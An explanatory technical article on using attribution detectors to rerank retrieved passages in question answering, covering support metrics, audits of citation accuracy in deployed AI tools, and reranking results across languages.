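# Reranking retrieved passages with an attribution detector in question answering

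## Retrieved passages and what counts as a supported answer

Retrieval-based question answering systems answer questions from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or the open web. One component searches the collection for relevant passages, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. The system usually shows the user one or more of these passages as the source, so a reader can check the answer, but the source may not support it. An attribution detector is a trained model that scores whether a given passage supports a given answer. Engineers can use its scores to rerank candidate passages or whole answers, which means reordering them and keeping the best.

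### From question to cited passage

A user might ask in what year the lighthouse at Carrow Point, an invented example, was first lit. The *retriever* searches the collection and returns the passages that best match the question, called the *passage pool*. Some retrievers count shared words, while others turn the question and the passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The pool is often larger than the language model can read. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, retrieved 100 passages of 100 words each for every question, but the version of ChatGPT they mostly used had room for about five. Newer models can read far more, but the system still has to decide which passages go in first.

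An ordinary *reranker* is a second model that scores each passage in the pool for relevance to the question and sorts the pool by that score. The *generator*, the language model that writes the answer, then reads the top few passages. Suppose it writes "1871". The system still has to pick a passage to show with the answer, and the choice isn't obvious, because the generator may have used several passages to write one short answer. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) examines CORA, a multilingual system whose generator reads between five and ten passages on average, depending on the language. The simplest policy is to show the top-ranked passage, but the reranker sorted the pool before any answer existed, so its scores don't measure whether that passage supports "1871".

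Here is a pool of four passages for the lighthouse question, all invented.

| Passage | Text | Relevant? | Supports "1871"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, visitor guide | Carrow Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall and opens to visitors in April. | Yes | No |
| B, local newspaper | Keepers lit the lamp at Carrow Point lighthouse for the first time in March 1871. | Yes | Yes |
| C, harbour board history | The board made its last payment for Carrow Point lighthouse in 1871. | Yes | No |
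| D, travel blog | The light at Carrow Point lighthouse has shone since 1874. | Yes | No |

All four passages are relevant, and a reranker that scores only relevance could reasonably put any of them near the top. *Support* is narrower than relevance. A passage supports an answer if a reader could conclude the answer to the question from that passage alone. Only passage B does that for "1871". Passage C is easy to mistake for support because it mentions both the lighthouse and the right year, but it gives 1871 as the year of a payment.

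*Influence* is a matter of what the generator did with the passages. Suppose engineers delete C from the pool, run the generator again and get a different answer, whereas deleting B changes nothing. Then C influenced the answer and B did not, even though B is the passage that supports it. The generator might also have produced "1871" from its training data and ignored the pool entirely. (Some papers use the word "attribution" for influence as well as for support, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

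An answer's truth is also separate from its support. If the keepers' log confirms 1871, then "1871" is true whichever passage the system cites, including the useless passage A. If the generator had written "1874" and cited D, the answer would have been fully supported but false. Of these properties, a detector scores only support.

### The two questions put to raters

The standard definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

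The statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. In one of their examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was at its release, and the system replies that he was 25 years old. The rater has to read this as claiming that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. An encyclopedia paragraph with Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the claim even though it does not contain the number 25, because a reader can work out his age by subtraction.

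Raters therefore answer two questions in order. They first see the response and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can interpret all of the information in the response. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because raters who can see it may excuse a vague answer by filling in the missing context themselves. Raters who answer "yes" then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of that information. They answer "no" if the wording is misleading, context is missing or a detail is slightly changed, and a single unsupported part fails the whole response. For example, "3 March 1871" would fail against passage B, which gives only the month. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other measures.

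People still disagree about borderline cases. Muller and colleagues asked raters whether a passage describing the United States as composed of 50 states supported the answer "50" to an oddly worded question about how many *countries* there are in the United States. English-speaking raters accepted the answer, but Telugu-speaking raters, working from a translation, did not, perhaps because they were less used to the idea of an American state and read the question more literally. Across five languages, individual raters working in the language of the question agreed with the majority verdict 86 to 92 percent of the time, which roughly indicates how precise any measurement of support can be.

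Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, built a task around this definition. The input is a question *x*, and the output is a pair: an answer *a* and a pointer *c* to a passage in a fixed collection. For a question about the order of Netflix's Marvel shows, for instance, the output is a list of six titles together with a Wikipedia paragraph that dates each series. Several raters judge each triple of question, answer and passage. Let *h* be 1 if the majority answer yes to both AIS questions, and 0 otherwise. Over *n* test questions, the *support rate* is

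$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, a_i, c_i).$$

Replacing *h* with a detector's verdict gives an automatic estimate, AutoAIS. Many questions have several acceptable answers, and each answer may have several supporting passages, so nobody can list them all in advance. The task is appealing partly because it gives raters a passage to read with each answer, so they don't have to search for evidence themselves.

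### Exact match, citation recall and citation precision

*Exact match*, the older way to score a short answer, counts an answer as right only if its wording equals a reference answer. It is easy to compute but ignores the passages. If the reference is "1871", the answer "1871" passes even if the system cites the visitor guide. The answer "the spring of 1871" fails, even if the cited passage contains those words. Muller and colleagues found that correct answers without a supporting passage are common in practice.

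Longer answers need a finer measure, since each sentence may have its own citations. Gao and colleagues defined two scores, both of which use an automatic model to make yes-or-no judgements of support. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if both its passage fails to support the sentence on its own and the remaining citations support the sentence without it.

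Suppose the generator writes three sentences about Carrow Point, citing passages from the pool above.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers first lit the lamp at Carrow Point lighthouse in March 1871. | A, B | 1 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Carrow Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall, and the harbour board made its last payment for it in 1871. | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 1 |
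| Shipwrecks near the point stopped within a year. | C | 0 | C: 0 |

B alone supports the first sentence, so A is irrelevant. In the second, each passage supports a different half of the sentence, so both count. C contains nothing about shipwrecks. Recall is therefore 2/3, or 67 percent, and precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. The precision rule is harsh on partial support, because a citation that supports half of a sentence scores 0 if no other citation supports the rest.

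Neither score measures the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returns the first two sentences of the top passage and cites that passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its answers missed much of what the question asked for. Anyone who uses support as a target also needs a separate measure of correctness.

### Audits of deployed tools

Current products still give unsupported answers. In the audits, much as in the invented pool, support does not always coincide with relevance or truth.

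A page can be relevant to a sentence without supporting it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents on 130 questions and used a judge model to compare their sentences with the web pages they cited. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 81 to 96 percent of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent led to a page that supported the sentence. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the supported share fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92 percent. The absolute figures are probably somewhat too low, because the software that matched citations to sentences applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the model may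 not have meant it to cover.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported an audit of 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. About 91 percent answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by the cited sources. A summary did not count as fully supported if even one side remark lacked support. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67 percent had support. Oumi, which ran the audit, sells tools for building attribution detectors and used its own detector to judge support, with a small check by hand. It compared claims only with the fragments of each page that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

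The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article on the same audit, includes a case similar to the lighthouse one. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. The summary linked to three pages: a Facebook post with photographs but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

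The largest of the human-rated audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent. That figure includes answers with no source at all, which came mostly from Gemini at the time, so the share of answers citing a real source that doesn't support them must be lower. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

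The other audits use a model to count supported statements, and some counts are more reliable than others. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran 303 questions through nine public search and research tools. For the deep-research tools, between 12.5 and 97.5 percent of relevant statements were unsupported. But the judge model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on a sample of 100, so the extremes deserve some suspicion.

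In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined where claims had support when the citations next to them didn't provide it. They used conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 prompts through the same companies' models. Their automated judgements agreed with human ones 93 percent of the time. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Amani and colleagues worry that the agents use these pages without giving credit, which may be true, although a page can support a claim without having influenced it. Either way, citing a different page from those already retrieved would have given these claims a good citation. Another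 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any cited or retrieved page, so fixing them requires a different search or a different answer.

A detector can help with both kinds of failure, depending on where engineers put it. The most limited use is to choose which passage to cite after the answer is written, which leaves the answer unchanged. Engineers can also use the detector to rerank the pool before passing it to the generator, or sample several answers and return the one with the highest support score. The most far-reaching use is to train the generator with the detector's scores.

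## How an attribution detector scores a passage

Most attribution detectors treat support as a case of *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Researchers already had large sets of labelled NLI examples when they began to check citations automatically, so they could easily obtain a model for something close to the AIS test. The passage is the premise. An answer such as "1871" doesn't assert anything on its own, so a fixed template combines it with the question to form the hypothesis.

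### From passage to score

Muller and colleagues gave their models one line of text for each passage *p*, question *q* and answer *a*:

> premise: "*p*" hypothesis: the answer to the question "*q*" is "*a*"

In the lighthouse example, the hypothesis is 'The answer to the question "When did keepers first light the lamp at Carrow Point?" is "1871".' The hypothesis now makes sense without the original exchange, as the AIS definition requires.

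A common choice of model is T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Engineers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task, until it writes "1" when the premise entails the hypothesis and "0" when it doesn't. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Bohnet and colleagues used the probability of the positive label as the score:

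$$s(q,a,p)=P(\text{positive label}\mid p,q,a).$$

Here are invented scores for the four lighthouse passages and the answer "1871".

| Passage | Score | Verdict with a threshold of 0.5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, local newspaper | 0.96 | Supports | 1 |
| C, harbour board history | 0.38 | Does not support | 2 |
| D, travel blog | 0.03 | Does not support | 3 |
| A, visitor guide | 0.02 | Does not support | 4 |

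Passages can be ranked by score alone, but a yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold. Bohnet and colleagues used 0.5, while Muller and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of examples. A ranking always puts some passage first, however low its score. If the retriever had missed B, C would have come first with 0.38, and the system would have cited it unless a threshold ruled it out.

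Muller and colleagues give a real example of a passage like C. CORA, the multilingual system they examined, was asked about the language of the Marma people of Bangladesh and correctly answered "Burmese". One passage in its pool describes Burmese as a Sino-Tibetan language whose oldest religious texts date from the tenth century and says that most people in Myanmar speak some dialect of it. The passage doesn't mention the Marma, so a reader who didn't already know of their connection with Burmese couldn't learn it there. The premise therefore doesn't entail the hypothesis, and the score should be close to 0.

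A detector could wrongly give this passage a high score for two reasons. The word "Burmese" occurs throughout the passage, so a model that relies on shared words will score it highly. A large language model may also have learned from its training data that the Marma speak a form of Burmese, and score the hypothesis highly because it is true, whether or not the passage supports it.

### String matching, question answering, NLI and PaLM 2

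Muller and colleagues compared several detectors on XOR-AttriQA, their collection of about 10,000 human-labelled examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The simplest is string matching, which needs no training. It accepts a passage that contains the text of the answer, and rejects every passage when the answer is "yes" or "no".

Another detector is mT5, a multilingual version of T5, fine-tuned on about 100,000 question-answering examples. Each positive example combined a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. The negative examples used other passages from the same Wikipedia article, so that the model couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. The training set apparently had no examples like passage D, which answers the question but gives a different year.

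The NLI detector was T5-11B, fine-tuned on about a million English examples of inference, fact verification and paraphrase. Because it handles only English, Muller and colleagues first translated each question, answer and passage into English. They also tuned PaLM 2, a much more capable Google model at the time, on about 250 labelled examples from XOR-AttriQA itself.

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ROC AUC (multiplied by 100).

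| Language | String matching | Question-answering mT5 | T5-11B with NLI | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 87.1 / 78.5 | 89.4 / 92.0 | 91.8 / 95.2 | 92.8 / 96.3 |
| Finnish | 85.6 / 78.3 | 88.3 / 92.2 | 91.2 / 96.0 | 92.6 / 96.9 |
| Japanese | 90.4 / 77.3 | 91.5 / 92.9 | 95.1 / 95.7 | 95.8 / 97.1 |
| Russian | 87.5 / 80.0 | 91.0 / 94.7 | 92.4 / 96.0 | 94.5 / 98.2 |
| Telugu | 88.6 / 88.3 | 92.4 / 96.8 | 94.2 / 95.1 | 94.2 / 96.1 |

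ROC AUC, or AUC for short, is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, but it has a simpler meaning. Draw one supported example and one unsupported example at random. AUC is the probability that the supported one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-}).$$

The metric does not depend on a threshold. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5, and one that always ranks supported examples above unsupported ones gets 1.

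PaLM 2 has the best or joint best accuracy in every language. It had an advantage because its training examples came from the same raters and question-answering system as the test examples. This can't fully explain its accuracy, because an mT5 model tuned on the same small sample reached only 70 to 84 percent in Bengali, Finnish and Telugu. PaLM 2 also matched the raters' majority verdict slightly more often than individual raters did, which leaves little room for improvement on this dataset.

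It also recognised 86 to 96 percent of the supported answers that exact match would have marked wrong. For example, the reference answer to a Telugu question about the largest organ in the human body was "the liver", but CORA answered "the skin" and had a passage to support it.

### High accuracy from string matching

String matching would accept the Marma passage, yet it exceeds 90 percent accuracy in Japanese because most of the examples are negative. Raters found support for the answer in only about 12 percent of the top-ranked Japanese passages, so a program that always output "no" would be right on about 88 percent of them.

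Suppose that 10 of 100 examples are supported. String matching accepts 6 of them and misses the other 4, perhaps because the passage words the answer differently. It also wrongly accepts 4 of the 90 unsupported examples because they happen to contain the answer. Its accuracy is 92 percent, even though it missed 40 percent of the supported examples and 40 percent of those it accepted were unsupported. These errors are clearer in the AUC, which for a detector that outputs only yes or no is the average of the share of supported examples it accepts and the share of unsupported examples it rejects. In this example, the AUC is (6/10 + 86/90)/2, or about 0.78, close to the real figure for Japanese.

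A reranker only has to order the passages for one question, but AUC pools the examples from all questions, so even AUC doesn't directly measure how well a detector does this. Suppose a test set has ten questions with ten passages each, and only one passage supports its answer. The detector scores that passage 0.90, another passage for the same question 0.95, and the other 98 below 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 99 percent, and its AUC is 98/99, or 0.99, but it ranks the wrong passage first for the only question that has a supporting passage.

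Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AttrScore-3B, a 3-billion-parameter attribution detector, in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. It had an AUC of 0.88 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. On a different dataset, they used it to rank the passages of a research paper by how well they supported an answer, and the passage that humans had marked came first only 58 percent of the time. With BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query, that passage came first 69 percent of the time. However, BM25 cannot replace a detector, because a passage that contradicts a claim can share as many words with it as one that supports it. On SciFact, supporting and contradicting passages had almost the same word overlap with the claim.

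### Where to set the threshold

Detectors that rank examples about equally well can label them very differently. Goo and colleagues ran five detectors on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, each with its usual threshold or prompt. They reported AUC for the three that produce a continuous score.

| Detector | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 0.88 |
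| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% | |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 0.87 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 0.90 |

AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI, a small NLI model, are at opposite ends of the table although their AUCs are nearly the same. Most of the difference must therefore come from their thresholds. When Goo and colleagues applied the five detectors to the same cited answers from AI research tools, the share of citations counted as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent. Much of the increase came from strict detectors rejecting good citations. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, when one detector flagged a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 percent of the time. An unsupported rate is close to meaningless without the name of the detector and its threshold, which is also a problem for several of the audits of deployed tools.

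Goo and colleagues' remedy is a "citation guard" that sets the threshold from human labels. They collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. For a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is

$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

and the guard flags every citation that scores τ or less. With 99 labelled citations and a tolerated miss rate of 10 percent, *k* is 90, so the ninetieth score becomes the threshold. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the *n* + 1 positions in the order. It therefore falls at or below τ with probability at least 1 − α. The argument works for any detector, however poor, but a poor one will flag many more good citations along the way.

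The guarantee can fail when the assumption about the distribution does not hold. Goo and colleagues took their unsupported examples from other passages of the same paper. These were fairly easy to reject, with a mean score of 0.20, and the rule caught the promised 90 percent of them. SciFact's unsupported claims come with passages on the right topic, like the Marma passage, and had a mean score of 0.50. The same threshold caught only 37 percent of them. Labelling examples from the system's own output and recalculating τ restores the guarantee, but gives people more flags to review.

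### Longer answers and partial support

A short answer fits into one hypothesis and usually needs one passage. A longer answer may rely on several passages, in which case an engineer can join them or split the answer.

For each sentence, Gao and colleagues' software joins the titles and texts of all the cited passages into a single premise, with the sentence as the hypothesis. This allows a detector to combine facts. If George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album were in separate passages, only the two together would support a statement of his age at its release. Many detectors can take in only a limited amount of text, so a long premise may not fit. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting a passage off after a fixed length inflates the apparent unsupported rate severalfold. They instead move a window along the passage, so that support anywhere in it counts.

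Splitting divides the hypothesis into separate claims. The sentence about the lighthouse's height and the harbour board's last payment, for example, contains two claims, and the detector can score each one against each passage. A sentence counts as supported only if every claim in it has support, so its score is the lowest of its claims' scores.

This makes the detector less likely to miss a single wrong detail, but more likely to reject a fully supported sentence. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence with four claims passes only $0.95^4$, or about 81 percent, of the time.

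In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) measured a similar trade-off on 29,320 human-labelled claims. GauntletScore, which their company sells, splits each claim into parts and has two or three models check each part. It caught 77 percent of unsupported claims and kept 82 percent of supported ones. One of the same models, checking each claim whole, caught 67 percent and kept 89 percent. Some of the difference comes from combining several models rather than from splitting claims. GauntletScore helped most on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the single model caught 21. It did worst on sentences from Wikipedia, where it kept 71 percent of the supported ones and the single model kept 88 percent.

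Neither method handles partial support well, because most detectors learn from only two labels. A score of 0.5 means that the model assigns the positive label a probability of one half, not that the passage supports half of the sentence. Splitting the sentence helps when the supported and unsupported parts are separate claims, but not when a single claim is roughly right.

Gao and colleagues used a T5-11B detector of the same kind as Muller and colleagues' and compared its verdicts with those of paid raters. The detector agreed with the raters 85.1 percent of the time on citation recall, but only 77.6 percent of the time on citation precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Partial support probably explains much of this gap. For precision, raters could also choose "partially supports", and they gave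 credit for it as long as the sentence had full support overall. The detector had no such option, and the raters agreed with only 66 percent of its judgments that a citation was irrelevant. Gao and colleagues also tried asking ChatGPT to identify partial support, with poor results.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Those agreement figures date from 2023, and detectors have since become much cheaper and somewhat more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors and trained a model of only 770 million parameters on them. From these examples, the model learned to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost, which matters for a reranker that has to score every passage in a large pool.

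They also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now the usual benchmark for detectors, which brings together human-labelled datasets from earlier research. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as checking whether a given context logically supports a statement. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, whose formula *HalluGuard* (2025) gives as

$$\text{BAcc}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

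*TP* counts the supported claims that the detector accepts, and *FN* those it rejects. *TN* counts the unsupported claims that it rejects, and *FP* those it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the same average of two rates as the AUC of a yes-or-no detector. It matters here for the opposite reason from before, because 78 percent of LLM-AggreFact's test claims are supported. A program that always said "yes" would have a plain accuracy of 78 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

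In October 2025, *HalluGuard* listed Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, at 77.6. By mid-November 2026, the five best published systems scored between 78.5 and 79.5, according to Hobbs and Hinson, whose own system reached 79.51. All five are "decision models", a type introduced in 2026 that answers a closed question with a probability instead of text, so their output can be used directly as a ranking score. The order of these five means little, because the uncertainty in GauntletScore's result alone spans about two points. The labels are also public, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

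Accuracy varies much more between datasets than between detectors. GauntletScore reached 89 on one set of long-form answers, but only 60 on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. The leading published systems all scored between 59 and 61 on ExpertQA, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. The human labels may partly explain these low scores.

A detector that judges a long claim as a whole tends to accept it even when one detail is wrong, such as a quantity, a time or which of two sides did something. A stricter detector tends to make the opposite error, rejecting fair paraphrases or claims that include a trivial detail missing from the source. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents classify these errors and no person checked the results, so the categories are more trustworthy than any count of them.

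*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with people's. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and the US standards agency NIST supplies trained human judges for it. The judges and GPT-4o each labelled cited sentences from 45 systems as having full, partial or no support from the first passage cited. On the 6,742 sentences that judges labelled from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's 56 percent of the time. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 34 percent of the time. When other judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, the match rose to 72 percent, although some of them may have deferred to it.

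Most of the problems involved partial support. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, finding no support in 18 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the humans. It sometimes rated a passage as partial support when the passage only had a similar theme, treated related terms such as "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent, or overlooked the end of a sentence.

The humans made mistakes too. They missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage and sometimes seem to have relied on their own knowledge of the topic. Another person rechecked 537 of the disagreements without seeing the earlier labels. For disagreements from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original judge 31 percent. Low agreement with human labels therefore doesn't show that the model is usually at fault. Agreement between two models is also weak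 evidence that their labels are correct, because Meta's Llama 3.1 tended to agree with GPT-4o in the same disagreements, and both overused the "partial" label.

Averages over many answers are much more reliable than individual verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79. Bohnet and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS and human support rates across systems, but a much lower and more variable one on single questions. A reranker can't benefit from averaging because it has to choose a passage for each question from a handful of individual scores.

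## Choosing the passage after the answer is written

Once the generator has written an answer *a* to the question *q*, the system still holds the pool *P* that the retriever returned. The software pairs *a* with each passage in the pool, runs the detector on every pair and cites the passage with the highest score:

$$c=\arg\max_{p\in P}\; s(q,a,p).$$

For the answer "1871", the system would cite passage B, the local newspaper, even if the retriever had ranked the visitor guide first. Engineers don't have to retrain the generator or run it again, so the method works even with a commercial model that they can't modify.

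Since the answer stays the same, exact match and every other score that depends only on the answer also stay the same. If the answer were "1874", the detector would choose passage D. Citing a passage that fully supports a false answer could do more harm than citing a useless one, because a reader who opens the visitor guide and finds no date has a reason to doubt the answer.

The pool also limits how much the support rate can rise. With *h* again standing for the raters' majority verdict, the *ceiling* is the share of answers that at least one passage in their pool supports:

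$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p\in P_i} h(x_i,a_i,p).$$

Reranking cannot raise the support rate above the share of answers that have a supporting passage in their pool. Suppose 40 of 100 answers have one, and the detector ranks a supporting passage first for 36 of them. The support rate is 36 percent, and a perfect detector would raise it to 40 percent. Retrieving more passages can raise this limit, but it also gives the detector more unsuitable passages that might outscore a supporting one.

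### CORA in five languages

Muller and colleagues measured the maximum possible effect of reranking and its actual effect on the same system, CORA. Its retriever searches Wikipedia in many languages at once, and its generator is a fairly small multilingual model. They used 146 questions in Japanese, 396 in Bengali, and numbers in between for the other languages. Three raters judged each question, answer and passage together in the language of the question, with machine translation where necessary, and the majority decided.

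The raters judged the top passage and the other passages the generator had read, so we can calculate a ceiling. For reranking, Muller and colleagues used the T5-11B NLI detector on English translations. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Language | Retriever's top passage | Any passage (ceiling) | After reranking | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
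| Bengali | 27.9% | 45.6% | 39.2% | 11.3 | 64% |
| Finnish | 38.7% | 50.9% | 46.0% | 7.3 | 60% |
| Japanese | 11.8% | 37.3% | 29.1% | 17.3 | 68% |
| Russian | 27.5% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 12.1 | 90% |
| Telugu | 23.3% | 31.7% | 30.3% | 7.0 | 83% |
| Average | 25.8% | 41.3% | 36.8% | 11.0 | 71% |

Muller and colleagues describe this as an average relative increase of 55.9 percent, which is the mean of the relative gains for the five languages. Japanese has a large effect on that mean. Its support rate rose by 146 percent, largely because it started at only 11.8 percent, while the mean gain for the other four languages is 33 percent. The average support rate across all five languages rose from 25.8 to 36.8 percent, a gain of 11.0 points, or about 43 percent. Neither calculation is wrong, but the change in the average rate gives a better idea of what a typical user would notice.

 

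The paper's text also gives the Telugu result as 31.7 percent, but that figure is the ceiling. The table gives the result as 30.3 percent, and only this figure fits the 30 percent gain that the text quotes in the same sentence as the 31.7 percent.

The Japanese ceiling of 37.3 percent is also inconsistent with other figures from Muller and colleagues, who give separate support rates for answers that exactly match the reference and for all other answers. Their figures for the top passage imply that about a quarter of the Japanese answers were exact matches. With that share, the ceilings for the two groups (53.1 and 23.7 percent) combine to about 31 percent. If 31 percent is right, the detector came much closer to the ceiling in Japanese than the table suggests. The support rates are based on only 146 to 396 questions and have standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the differences between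 languages in the share of the gap closed may be due to chance.

On average, about 59 percent of answers had no supporting passage in the pool. After reranking, 63 percent of answers still had a citation that didn't support them, so a missing passage explains about 93 percent of the remaining failures. Muller and colleagues left reranking with PaLM 2, their most accurate detector, for future work, but it could have raised the share of answers with a supporting citation by at most 4.4 points.

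Adding passages to the pool doesn't necessarily help. CORA often retrieves English passages for questions in other languages, and they made up 49 percent of what it retrieved for Bengali questions. Yet only about 3 percent of Bengali answers, and 0.3 percent of Telugu answers, were supported by an English passage but by none in the question's language.

Even correct answers often had no supporting passage. Among answers that exactly matched the reference, the share without one was 7 percent in Telugu, 20 percent in Finnish, about 33 percent in Bengali and Russian, and 47 percent in Japanese, the only figure given in the paper's abstract. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly on yes-or-no questions. Asked in Japanese whether Karl Marx was a historian, CORA answered "yes", which matched the reference, but the passage shown with this example only describes Marxism as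 a system of socialist thought. In other cases, such as the question about the Marma language, the passage had some of the information needed and the generator may have supplied the rest from its training. Exact match counts all of these answers as successes, but reranking can't provide a supporting passage for any of them.

### Fifty passages per answer

Bohnet and colleagues tried the same idea in English, with larger pools of 50 passages. Their detector was also a T5-11B NLI model. They used 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google, and five raters judged each answer together with its cited Wikipedia paragraph.

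*Retrieve-then-read* systems follow the usual order, searching before they answer. In *post-hoc retrieval*, PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answers from memory, and the system then searches with the question and answer joined together. Reranking raised the support rate from 65.5 to 71.4 percent for the best retrieve-then-read system and from 55.6 to 59.0 percent for the best post-hoc system.

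Each of these rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating the two measurements in each pair as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2+1.4^2}\approx 2.1$$

points for retrieve-then-read, and about the same for post-hoc retrieval. The gain of 5.9 points is almost three times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. The gain of 3.4 points is only 1.6 times its standard error, and a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in nine if reranking had no effect. A comparison question by question could be more precise, since the post-hoc system gave the same answers with and without reranking, but Bohnet and colleagues don't report one.

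A more serious problem with the retrieve-then-read result is that its exact match rose from 41.1 to 53.3 percent, which is impossible if the answers stayed the same. The table below adds some other variants that Bohnet and colleagues tested.

| What the generator read | How the system chose the citation | Exact match | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved passage | The passage it read | 41.1% | 65.5% |
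| 50 retrieved passages | Retriever's top passage | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| 50 retrieved passages | Highest-ranked passage containing the answer | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Unclear | Highest detector score | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| Nothing | Retriever's top passage | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Nothing | Highest-ranked passage containing the answer | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Nothing | Highest detector score | 49.5% | 59.0% |

In the retrieve-then-read system, the generator probably read all 50 passages and wrote one answer, and the detector then only chose the citation. According to the paper, the system generated the answer from the passage with the highest detector score, but the detector needs an answer before it can score a passage. The generator could have written a separate answer from each passage, but then the system's exact match score would be unlikely to equal the 53.3 percent of the variants that read all 50 passages.

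If so, a fair baseline would have to use the same answers, and the system that scored 65.5 percent gave different ones. For the same answers, the detector gained 20.4 points over citing the retriever's top passage and 8.1 points over citing the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer. The post-hoc comparison doesn't have this problem, because PaLM wrote its answers before any search.

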